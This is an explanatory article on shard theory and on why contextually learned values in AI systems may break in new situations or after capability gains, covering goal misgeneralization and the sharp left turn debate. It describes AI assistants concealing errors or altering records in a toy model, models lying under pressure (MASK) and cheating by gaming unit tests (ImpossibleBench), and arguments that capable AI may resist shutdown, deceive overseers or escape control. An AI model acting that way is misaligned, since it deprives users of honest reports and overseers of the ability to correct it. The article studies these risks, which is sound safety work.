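# Brittleness of contextually learned values in novel situations and after capability gains

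## What is a contextually learned value?

Shard theory is an account of how learning systems, human or artificial, acquire values. According to the theory, a trained agent's values are influences on its decisions, each of which activates in situations like the ones in which past rewards built it. Critics worry that such values will fail to activate, or activate wrongly, when the agent faces situations and options absent from its training, or when it becomes much more capable than it was while the values were forming.

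Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the theory in 2022 as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They began with people because people are the only known general learners that end up with human values.

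### The terms the theory builds on

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters so that the actions that preceded the reward become more likely in similar situations. Working out which earlier actions to strengthen is called credit assignment. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the agent's current situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

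A capable agent also has a world model, which consists of the concepts and predictive machinery it uses to represent its surroundings and foresee consequences. It learns much of this model through prediction, without needing reward. A child learns that a cup pushed off a table will fall, whether or not anything pleasant follows. An abstraction is a concept in the world model that covers many particular cases. For example, "friend" covers people who look and sound nothing alike.

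Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. Researchers call the new situations out-of-distribution. Pope described an example in a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast. Some language models, which are networks that learn by predicting text, already contain an internal representation of whether one sentence logically follows from another. Researchers trained such models further to classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Depending on the training examples, the resulting classifier sometimes relied on how many words the two sentences shared. It was perfectly accurate on the training data, where shared words and logical consequence went together, but failed on test pairs where they did not. Shared vocabulary was a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not accompany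 it later.

### How reward builds a shard

Pope and Turner's central claim is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than giving the agent a goal. After many such events, the agent has a collection of influences, called shards, that are each activated in particular circumstances. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from October 2022, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the reward center in a person's brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person towards spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

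*Shard* is a wider term than *value* in ordinary speech. Few people would list doughnuts among their values, but many have a doughnut shard.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) restates this idea in machine learning terms. A system can work out the best action afresh each time, or it can store responses that earned reward and reuse them. Common reinforcement learning methods produce stored responses, so on this view shards are cached behaviors.

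Pope and Turner's main example shows how a shard could start out like a reflex and grow into something more. A baby tastes juice, and the sugar triggers reward circuitry that is present from birth. The reward strengthens the computation that was active just before, which was something like "pouch in front of me, so grab". On another day the pouch is out of reach or out of sight, and the baby happens to turn or crawl before grabbing, so the reward strengthens that movement too. As the world model improves, the baby can represent a pouch it does not see, and the computations that precede reward come to include predicting where the pouch is and choosing a route. By this stage the shard can be activated by thinking about juice as well as by seeing it, and it works through the concept of juice in the baby's world model, without anyone having had to install a goal of obtaining juice.

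Turner takes the anatomy further, with candy, in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*. The candy shard there consists of smaller rules, or subshards, of which Turner writes out three:

- If the visual concept of candy is active at the center of the field of view, grab the object that activated it.
- If hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6 and the half-formed current plan makes candy look obtainable, tell the planning machinery to make candy a subgoal.
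- If the word "candy" reaches the ears and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The grabbing rule is close to a reflex, while the rule about hunger and blood sugar passes a task to a general planner, which can pursue it in sophisticated ways. A realistic candy value would contain a few thousand such rules, learned from tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime. Turner argues that no single rule matters much. A person would still value candy if the salivation rule disappeared, had its hunger threshold lowered to 14, or responded to "sweets".

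Other changes matter more. If the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the result would be someone who eats flowers when hungry. The value also depends on how strong the rules are, how wide a range of contexts activates them, and how often those contexts come up.

### A mapping from contexts, compared with a ranking of outcomes

In Turner's notation, a policy is a function from *C*, the set of mental contexts, to *A*, the set of actions. A mental context includes the agent's hunger, memories and half-formed plans as well as what is in front of it. Actions include mental ones, such as choosing what to think about next. A value is part of the mechanism that computes this function.

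*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which separates the theory into parts that can be judged one at a time, describes a simple way for several shards to combine. Each active shard adds to the log-probability of certain actions, and the network turns the sums into probabilities. Write *sᵢ(c, a)* for the push that shard *i* gives to action *a* in context *c*. Then

P(a | c) = exp(Σᵢ sᵢ(c, a)) / Σ_b exp(Σᵢ sᵢ(c, b)),

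where *b* runs over all available actions. If shard *i* is inactive in context *c*, its push is zero for every action and it drops out of the formula. The agent then chooses exactly as it would if it had never acquired that value.

A utility function, the standard way to describe a rational agent, differs from a contextually learned value because it applies in every context. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected number. Even a bad utility function ranks outcomes nobody has ever seen as readily as familiar ones.

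The two pictures imply different everyday behavior. On AXRP, Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they will eat them. Pope replied that this makes little sense for someone with one fixed utility for Oreos and another for fitness, who would just balance the two. It makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one shard while more abstract thoughts about health activate another, which can then lead the person to keep Oreos out of sight. Filan, who is vegan, also pointed out that an abstract moral view determines what he orders from a menu. Pope thought this unusual but possible. The example at least shows that a contextual value need not be narrow, since a principle about animals can be active in every restaurant.

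*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models shift people's priorities, adopts the usual definition in psychology of values as "trans-situational goals", whose importance is relative to that of other values. Under this definition, values hold across situations by definition, whereas in shard theory whether they do is an empirical question. The answer is not obvious for language models, since *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes the values they express as shifting with the framing of the prompt.

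### Which claims bear on new situations

In shard theory, shards mostly attach to concepts in the world model, and only occasionally to raw sensations or to reward itself. If so, a value can generalize as far as its concept does. A baby with a concept of juice can pursue a carton of it even if every reward so far involved a pouch. Turner's proposal for training an agent to value diamonds relies on the same mechanism. But the sentence classifiers had the right concept available, and further training attached their decisions to a different one. Training therefore has to connect the value to the agent's understanding of the intended thing, not just produce that understanding, and behavior in training may look the same whether or not it has made the connection.

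The other claim is that shards bid for plans in ways that worked before. "Bidding" is a metaphor for influencing a shared planner. On this account, a shard does not search for plans itself. If recalling a memory of juice has tended to produce plans that ended in juice, reward will have strengthened the habit of recalling it. If another way of influencing the planner never came up, there is no reason to expect the shard to use it. An agent's history therefore shapes both what it values and how those values influence its plans.

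A bid that worked in the past may not work now. *Disentangling Shard Theory* gives the example of someone who acquires a desire to see apples, which at first leads to plenty of apples. Later they come to value art, and the old desire now leads them to buy paintings of apples.

### What is a shard, exactly?

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who condensed shard theory into nine theses at the end of 2022, complained that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Chan also found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine to produce an action. Some of this is normal for a young research program, but the lack of detail is a problem when the question is how values carry over to new situations.

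Shard theory predicts that a shard will activate again if the new context is relevantly similar to the old ones. Without an independent measure of similarity, this prediction fits any result. An honest assistant might stay honest in a strange new setting or start lying, and either result can be explained afterwards by calling the setting similar or dissimilar. *Disentangling Shard Theory* makes the related criticism that, for ordinary reinforcement learning agents, "shard" is a name for certain sets of computations, and naming them does not by itself predict anything. It also reports Turner as saying that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

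Defenders reply that the theory does rule things out, because an agent's reinforcement history limits which shards it can have and what can activate them. That seems right for situations close to the history. How much it helps further away is less clear, and a toy model in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* shows the difficulty. The piece is sympathetic to shard theory but complains that there is no way to attach numbers to its concepts. It imagines an agent with one shard for eating doughnuts and one for staying thin, and gives each a number of bids for each feature of the surroundings:

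| Feature | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The model does not specify whether bids add or multiply when several features occur together. If the agent trained only in rooms with one feature at a time, both rules describe its training behavior equally well. Suppose it then enters a room with a doughnut and a mirror, and there is a second doughnut next door. The doughnut shard leads by 16 to 12 if bids add and by 50 to 10 if they multiply. An observer with complete knowledge of the agent's behavior in training could not tell which to expect.

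In the discussion below the same piece, the author does at least write that a shard model of a particular agent is wrong if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behavior, or if the function amounts to a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. This test is fair, but somebody has to run it on each agent separately, with the shards and contexts named in advance.

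### Why contextuality can look like a strength or a weakness

Turner regards the patchiness of shards as good news, and argues for this with a story about a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The child would then look for the plan she would rate highest, and a clever enough child would find plans that exploit mistakes in her judgment. The more plans the child can consider, the more the search favors those she overrates, so her judgment would have to be sound on every plan the child could think of. Alternatively, she could make the child care about working hard. That child has no reason to look for mistakes in her judgment, and the value can be imprecise. One student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both do well at school.

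On this view no single target has to be perfect everywhere, because the agent is not searching for the inputs on which its values give the most extreme response. Turner calls "maximizing" a shard a type error, because a shard is a part of the decision process and need not contain any quantity to maximize. An agent's values can even be bad in some contexts if its other values keep it out of those contexts. Turner's example is a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one vacation home. If he knows this about himself and does not start out in the house, he will stay away from it.

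Those conditions matter a good deal. The man has to know which house it is, and he has to be somewhere else when he decides. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may not know which of its values have stopped influencing its decisions, and whether it could find out by reasoning about itself is a separate question.

Human psychology may be less local than shard theory suggests. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning (learning to associate cues with outcomes), but that the theory omits top-down influences in the brain that may make value learning less local. If these influences are part of why people's values carry over well to new situations, an artificial agent without them might do worse. A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, thought that the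 theory describes current language models fairly well but that greater intelligence would probably break its assumptions.

Contextually learned values can fail in new situations because reward strengthens computations in the contexts where it arrives, and nothing ensures that those contexts include the ones where the value will matter most. Turner remarks that a person who never enters a situation that activates the candy shard should not be expected to eat much candy. That doesn't matter for candy, but if the value is a reluctance to harm people, a single situation that fails to activate it could be enough for someone to get hurt.

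## How could such a value fail in a situation it was not trained in?

A failure to activate is the most obvious way for a contextually learned value to go wrong in a new situation, but there are others. Suppose an AI assistant learned in training to tell users about its mistakes, and now finds an error in work it has already delivered. It might conceal the error for any of four reasons:

- Non-activation: in training, errors came up in conversation with a user. The assistant is now working alone through a queue of files, and nothing in that context activates the honesty shard.
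- Wrong target: the shard activates, but training attached it to a proxy, such as sounding candid. The assistant apologizes at length for possible shortcomings and never names the error.
- Outweighing: the shard activates and favors reporting the error, but a shard for getting the task accepted pushes harder the other way.
- Unrecognized option: the assistant can now edit the record that the user would check. It never had this option in training, and the honesty shard pushes neither for nor against it.

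These failures can look alike, since in every case the user does not learn of the error, but they need different fixes. Strengthening the honesty shard would help when other values outweigh it, but if the shard is attached to sounding candid, strengthening it will only produce longer apologies.

### How these failures differ from incompetence

In all four cases the assistant could have reported the error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls it capability misgeneralization when a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution, and goal misgeneralization when it competently advances an unintended goal.

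Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. The agent moved through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the bot and kept losing reward, although it could observe its own past rewards. This is goal misgeneralization, and the agent scored far worse than one moving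 at random.

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, gets it to do the task well. They define goal misgeneralization as a case where the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal. The model need not represent that other goal explicitly, so the definition can apply to a collection of shards. The definition fits non-activation least well, because when one value fails to activate, the resulting behavior may not fit any single goal.

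The two kinds of failure are hardest to tell apart for an unrecognized option. An assistant that alters a record may not understand that this misleads the user, or it may understand this without that knowledge affecting its honesty shard. One way to find out is to ask it, in a neutral setting, whether altering the record would mislead anyone. If it answers incorrectly, it needs a better world model, but if it answers correctly and alters the record anyway, more knowledge is unlikely to help.

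Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They first gave each language model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement, and then asked it neutrally about the same fact several times to establish what it believed. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of cases in which the model contradicted its belief ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The models cannot have given these answers out of ignorance, since they answered differently when asked neutrally. The results are less informative about which failure of values occurred, because a request for a press statement both adds a reason to lie and changes the context. Honesty may have been active but outweighed, or hardly active at all.

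The distinction between goals and capabilities matters because improving an agent's capabilities, the usual remedy for incompetence, can make the effects of a misdirected goal worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the evaluation is biased, the agent becomes more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

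### Why training may not expose a wrong target

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes when a proxy can be mistaken for the intended goal. Let α be the probability in training of a situation that distinguishes the two, and β the probability in deployment, with α < β. The paper focuses on the case where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Training then gives almost no reason to prefer the goal over its proxy, but the difference matters in almost every deployment situation.

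Shah and colleagues designed a simple game that shows how this can happen. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so in shard terms the influence towards shields had become only partly conditional on a monster being present.

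The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by succeeding. It also had the information it needed, since it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. More varied training also prevented the failure in CoinRun, another game in which earlier agents had learned an unintended goal.

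That remedy requires someone to think of the relevant variation beforehand. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she prefers them, and so keep booking tables during the pandemic even when she asks for video calls. Its training never included a pandemic. It also never included a major world war or a lack of clean water, and nobody can vary every such condition.

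### A worked example

The formula in the previous section adds up the shards' pushes into a score for each action, then turns the scores into the probabilities that the assistant will choose each one. The numbers used here are illustrative and were not measured in any real model.

Suppose an assistant's honesty shard adds 3 times its activation to the score for "report the error", and its task shard adds 2 times its activation to the score for "hide it". In a familiar setting the activations are 1 and 0.5, so the scores are 3 and 1. The assistant then reports the error with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8, or 88%.

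If the assistant moves to an unfamiliar setting where the honesty shard's activation is 0.2 and the task shard's is 1, the scores become 0.6 and 2, and reporting falls to 20%. Two of the four failures contribute to this drop. The honesty shard's weaker activation alone would have cut reporting to 40%, and the task shard's stronger activation alone would have cut it only to 73%.

In the next case, the activations are the familiar ones again, but the assistant has a third option, "alter the record". The task shard gives this action a score of 5 because an altered record makes the work look finished and correct. The honesty shard has no effect on it. The assistant now alters the record 87% of the time, though neither shard has changed. If the honesty shard did respond to the deception and subtracted 3 from the action's score, that rate would fall to 24%.

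| Case | Report | Hide | Alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 88% | 12% | unavailable |
| Unfamiliar setting | 20% | 80% | unavailable |
| Familiar setting, new option unrecognized | 12% | 2% | 87% |
| Familiar setting, new option recognized | 67% | 9% | 24% |

In this example, recognizing the new action helps about as much as doubling the honesty shard's strength. If the shard added 6 to reporting instead of 3 but still had no effect on the new action, the assistant would alter the record 27% of the time, compared with 24% if the shard recognized the action at its original strength. Recognition can still fail to prevent the alteration if the task shard outweighs the honesty shard. If the task shard scored the new action at 10 instead of 5, the assistant would alter the record 98% of the time even after the honesty shard subtracted 3.

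A test that offered only the old actions would not reveal any of this, because the ratio of reporting to hiding stays at about 7.4 to 1 after the new option appears.

A value can also be fully active but favor the wrong action. Suppose the honesty shard adds its 3 to "apologize vaguely" instead of "report the error", which then scores 0. If hiding still scores 1, the same arithmetic has the assistant apologizing vaguely 84% of the time and reporting the error 4% of the time.

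In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistent behavior. They split error into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". Incoherence grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, on all the tasks and frontier models they tested. They conclude that future failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

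But steady values can also produce inconsistent errors. If reporting counts as 1, hiding counts as 0, and *p* is the probability of reporting, the average squared error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is *p*. The assistant's errors are 88% incoherent in the familiar setting and 20% incoherent in the unfamiliar one, even though the same two shards have the same strengths in both. High error-incoherence therefore does not rule out a stable competing value, which may just rarely determine what the assistant does.

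### Values that only forbid

Turner's *robustness of positive values* describes how a value could fail to recognize a plan shaped by the AI's other values. Suppose developers penalize an AI in training whenever it kills someone, and this creates a strong shard of the form "if going to kill people, then don't". Turner expects this shard to remain primitive. A baby's juice shard leads to more juice, and so to more occasions for reward to extend the shard, but successfully not killing someone leads to nothing similar. Meanwhile, the AI's other values, perhaps for making paperclips, would be easier to satisfy without the prohibition. They may favor a plan for removing it in which the resulting deaths are not prominent, and such a plan would not activate the shard.

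Turner advises giving the AI a value of protecting or helping people instead. He offers the argument as a guess, and it is open to question because some aversions do seem to grow. For example, someone who dislikes moldy food may learn to check the fridge, throw things out and shop more often.

The toy model supports the advice for a different reason. If the honesty shard is replaced with a prohibition that subtracts 3 from "hide" and adds nothing to "report", the assistant still reports 88% of the time when those are its only two actions, so its behavior doesn't reveal which shard it has. If it can also alter the record, and neither shard responds to that option, the assistant with the positive value still reports 12% of the time. The assistant with the prohibition reports less than 1% of the time, because nothing in its shard favors reporting itself.

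Arbital's *Context disaster*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes a similar problem for an agent with a single fixed criterion, under the heading "more options, more problems". An AI that aims to produce smiles may at first be able to do so only through good work. Given more options, the same criterion may favor handing out heroin. Unlike this AI, the toy assistant has several values, so one can oppose what another favors. This helps only if the opposing value responds to the new option.

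### Changing the options of real models

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the options available to coding models without changing the models. They edited the unit tests for programming tasks, the short programs that check whether code works, so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time.

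The researchers then gave the models a phrase they could use to end the run and flag the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So a new option can also improve behavior when it gives a model a better way to act on a value that was being outweighed. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

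Wording had an even larger effect. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under a stricter one, which told it to stop and point out any flawed test. The prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable tasks. These results are evidence against incompetence as the cause of the cheating, and they suggest that GPT-5 already had a disposition to respect the instructions but needed the right context to act on it. They do not prove that it had this disposition, because an explicit order to stop also gives the model a new reason to stop.

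Some of the cheating resembled the unrecognized option. Every prompt forbade the models to modify the tests. Some models complied but wrote code that made any comparison come out as equal, or that gave a different answer each time a test called it, which defeated the ban's purpose. But the strictest prompt also told the models not to tailor their code to the tests, so failure to recognize the ban's purpose can't fully explain the cheating in those runs.

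### What the toy model leaves out

In the model, the agent chooses once from a fixed list of actions. A real agent has to think of its options, and its values influence which ones it thinks of. An honesty shard might keep the agent from thinking of altering the record, which would make it safer than the model implies. But planning can also make the agent less safe. It may alter a record by copying a file, correcting a date and saving the result, and none of these steps need look like deception. To prevent this, the shard would have to respond to the plan as a whole.

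The toy's shards also never change, whereas some agents keep learning while in use. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first became good at chopping and usually felled every tree. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and the forest recovered. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and no later learning could bring them back. Learning during use can therefore correct such a failure only if the early damage is reversible.

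Finally, the toy model treats the context as fixed, but an agent can sometimes influence its context in advance. Turner's kind man avoids the vacation home that makes him abusive. An assistant might likewise ask for read-only access to the record before starting work, while its honesty shard is active and there is no error to hide. Such a precaution covers only the routes that someone has foreseen. Zhong and colleagues imposed a similar restriction from outside by making the tests read-only. This was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not prevent tricks that involved no editing.

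## Why would a gain in capability be harder on values than ordinary novelty?

In most of the cases so far, the surroundings changed while the agent stayed much the same. A capability gain is an increase in what the system itself can understand, plan or do, whether from training, tools or resources. Like a flipped camera or a pandemic, it puts the system in unfamiliar situations. It also gives the system more options, lets it act with less supervision and makes its mistakes harder to undo.

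Extra options can change the toy assistant's behavior even if none of them is especially attractive. In its familiar setting, reporting an error scores 3 and hiding it scores 1, so it reports 88% of the time. Suppose it becomes able to think of other ways to avoid reporting, each scoring 2, and the honesty shard responds to none of them. One such option cuts reporting to 67%, ten cut it to 21%, and a hundred cut it to 3%. An assistant that always took the highest-scoring action would keep reporting until it thought of an option that scored more than 3, and a better planner is more likely to find one because it considers more options.

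Arbital gives a more formal version for an agent with a single utility function *U*, which differs from the human utility function *V*. In simplified notation, let π₁ be the plan that scores highest on *U* among those the agent can devise while it is weak, and π₂ the best among the larger set it can devise later. The agent becomes harmful if

V(π₁) > V(no AI) > V(π₂).

The old plans are still available, so π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ on the agent's own utility function, *U*.

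Supervision weakens because people give a more capable agent longer tasks and can follow less of what it does. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), people could still understand the models of the time by reviewing their work directly, with some help from other models when transcripts grew long. Such review lets people notice and step in when a value fails to activate. Once it stops working, the agent's good conduct depends on the value alone.

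The tree-chopping agent from the previous section could learn restraint only if the forest could grow back. People can likewise retrain an AI after most mistakes, but not after one that leaves them unable to control it.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that these changes will come together. Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He expects some AI to start performing well far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he expects its good conduct not to carry over. He calls this stage the "sharp left turn". His reasoning has four steps:

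1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make plans that work. Soares compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for anything else one might count.
2. Enough training on almost any demanding tasks therefore pushes a system towards general competence. Soares calls this an attractor well, since systems that start in different places slide towards the same one.
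3. General competence leaves open what the system uses it for. The aim is a "free parameter", and no equally strong force pulls it towards the aim the developers had in mind.
4. Competence also works against restraints. A system can pursue almost no aim once it is off, so better reasoning gives it grounds to resist shutdown and, where useful, to deceive the people in charge of it.

The contrast between beliefs and aims comes from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Steven Byrnes quotes the full passage in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), his review of the dispute. Yudkowsky argues that a broken way of forming beliefs produces bad predictions. Training penalizes these, and the repair fits with everything else the system has learned. But he argues that a great many aims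 are consistent with good behavior on a limited range of test cases, and nothing in the world penalizes a system for having the wrong one.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a restatement of the argument from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares two hypothetical flaws left by training. In the first, flawed training data leaves a model expecting answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. Its wrong answers make code fail or a bridge simulation produce nonsense, and the model tracks down the fault. In the second, raters rewarded flattery along with kindness, and the model comes to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice this about itself, but no code fails as a result, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

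The same piece adds that developers never fully know their training environments. An environment that differs from what they imagined will still teach some general skill, since even cheating on a test can take ingenuity, but it is much less likely to teach the intended value by accident.

This contrast is less clean than it sounds, because reality corrects competence better in some fields than in others. Byrnes points out that AI developers have a perfect external check for chess, video games and formal proofs, but not for military strategy, law or running a business. He thinks people make progress in the latter fields largely through discernment, a sense of whether ideas are coherent, which improves with practice. Since he wrote, AI has settled a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself for the first time, but mathematics is a field where computers can check the answer.

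People also correct faulty values to some extent, as when they catch liars or complain about flattery. But this depends on someone noticing the fault and still being able to correct it. Much of the later dispute is about how long people will be able to do both.

### What happens to a collection of shards?

Steps 3 and 4 are easiest to picture for an agent with one overall aim, but shard theory doesn't describe trained agents that way. A review of Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes a mechanism that starts from something closer to shards. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. Further training rewards performance, so the heuristics that are better at long-term planning gain influence. Alternatively, the network may change fairly abruptly into a single coherent agent. In both cases, training selects the new arrangement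 for its performance, and the new arrangement can perform better than the old collection while pursuing different goals.

The reviewer presents this as intuition and admits to not understanding the problem well. One gap in the argument is that training may keep rewarding good conduct along with performance, which would favor a coherent agent that also behaves well, at least in the situations the training covers. So the mechanism is most worrying when developers first train a model to behave well and then train it heavily on tasks that don't reward good conduct.

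### Could anything count against the prediction?

Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with a fictional developer called OpenMind. Its AI pursues goals stated in English across many simulated worlds. It leaves a game when certain characters tell it to, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral dilemmas correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. After the AI becomes far more capable, its training not to dismiss bad news still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

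If Soares's model is right, good behavior before the sharp left turn is weak evidence of good behavior after it. He accepts this and calls it inconvenient, since skeptics are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could watching AI pass certain capability thresholds without the turn, though he could not name the thresholds in advance. AI has become much more capable since 2022, but the essay gives no way to decide whether that gain is large enough to count.

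Alignment researchers who later tried to make the prediction more concrete split it into three claims:

- Capabilities will generalize to many domains for which nobody trained the system. In stronger versions this happens in all of them at the same time, or in a sudden jump.
- Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition.
- People will be unable to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem.

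The claims need not all be true. For example, capabilities might generalize widely over several years while people repair each alignment failure as it appears. A sudden jump in capability is also possible without any new skill. A system with many separate abilities might gain a long-term memory, or come to understand that it is an AI in training, and so use those abilities much better.

For contextually learned values, the claim about alignment techniques matters most. It does not require a sudden gain in capability, because a value can fail to keep up with a slow gain as well as a fast one, though the speed affects whether anyone catches the failure.

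### How much can human evolution tell us?

Soares's main example of capabilities generalizing further than alignment is the human species. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness well in their environment. Their descendants became able to reason about fitness, but they did not start to eat and have sex for its sake, and they invented condoms. Human abilities generalized well enough to take people to the moon, while the match between behavior and fitness broke down.

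Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genes carry over. Human culture removed this bottleneck. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates per second, or roughly 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

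AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers already spend most of their computing power on training one large model rather than on a slow search across millions of short-lived ones. Pope argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building a learner inside the learner, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised.

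Pope also rejects the part of the analogy that concerns values. People in modern cities grew up there. They were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in a city, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. A difference between them does not show that a trained agent's values break down in new conditions.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argued that if what an agent ends up valuing depends on the details of each training run, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques have reason to worry. He also objected that evolution must provide some evidence about the sharp left turn, because if civilization had developed slowly over millions of years, with people consciously trying to increase their genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as evidence against it.

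Pope replied in the discussion that the human jump supports a general tendency towards sharp left turns only if the jump would have been unlikely without that tendency. As a made-up example, suppose someone starts out 20% confident in the general tendency and thinks it would have made the human jump 99% likely. If the jump was only 5% likely otherwise, the human case should raise their confidence to 83%. If culture made the jump 90% likely anyway, it should raise their confidence only to 22%. Mowshowitz is right that the human case provides some evidence, but on Pope's account of the mechanism it provides very little.

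I find Pope persuasive on the speed of human progress, but Soares's four steps do not depend on evolution.

They rest on the claim that contact with the world corrects beliefs but not aims, and that claim could be true even if humans had never existed.

Byrnes, who also considers evolution a poor analogy, replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev builds humans with a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a taste for sweetness and a dislike of pain. She tests them in the Africa of the time, where their behavior serves genetic fitness well, and then leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress hunger. Nobody has upgraded the human brain while she was away. People accumulated knowledge and used it to create options Ev never considered, so the humans she built caused the distribution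 shift themselves.

It is debatable whether Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes summarizes the case that she should not: people still have children, the species has not gone extinct, and it may yet spread through the galaxy. He replies that Ev is fictional and could have had any of several goals in mind, but that she would be surprised whichever she had. The story is more a warning about prediction than a demonstration that values fail. Ev is also absent for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can be present while their systems develop.

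### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Even developers who stay around cannot test everything. As *AGI Ruin* observes, nobody can train an AI not to kill its operators by giving it real chances to kill them and penalizing it when it succeeds. The training has to happen where failure is survivable and still work in situations where failure would be fatal.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he divides the situations an AI may face into safe and dangerous inputs. An input is dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to go rogue successfully, for example by escaping human control. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs as often as they like, but they then have to rely on it to reject opportunities to go rogue on dangerous inputs,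 and they may not be able to recover if it fails even once.

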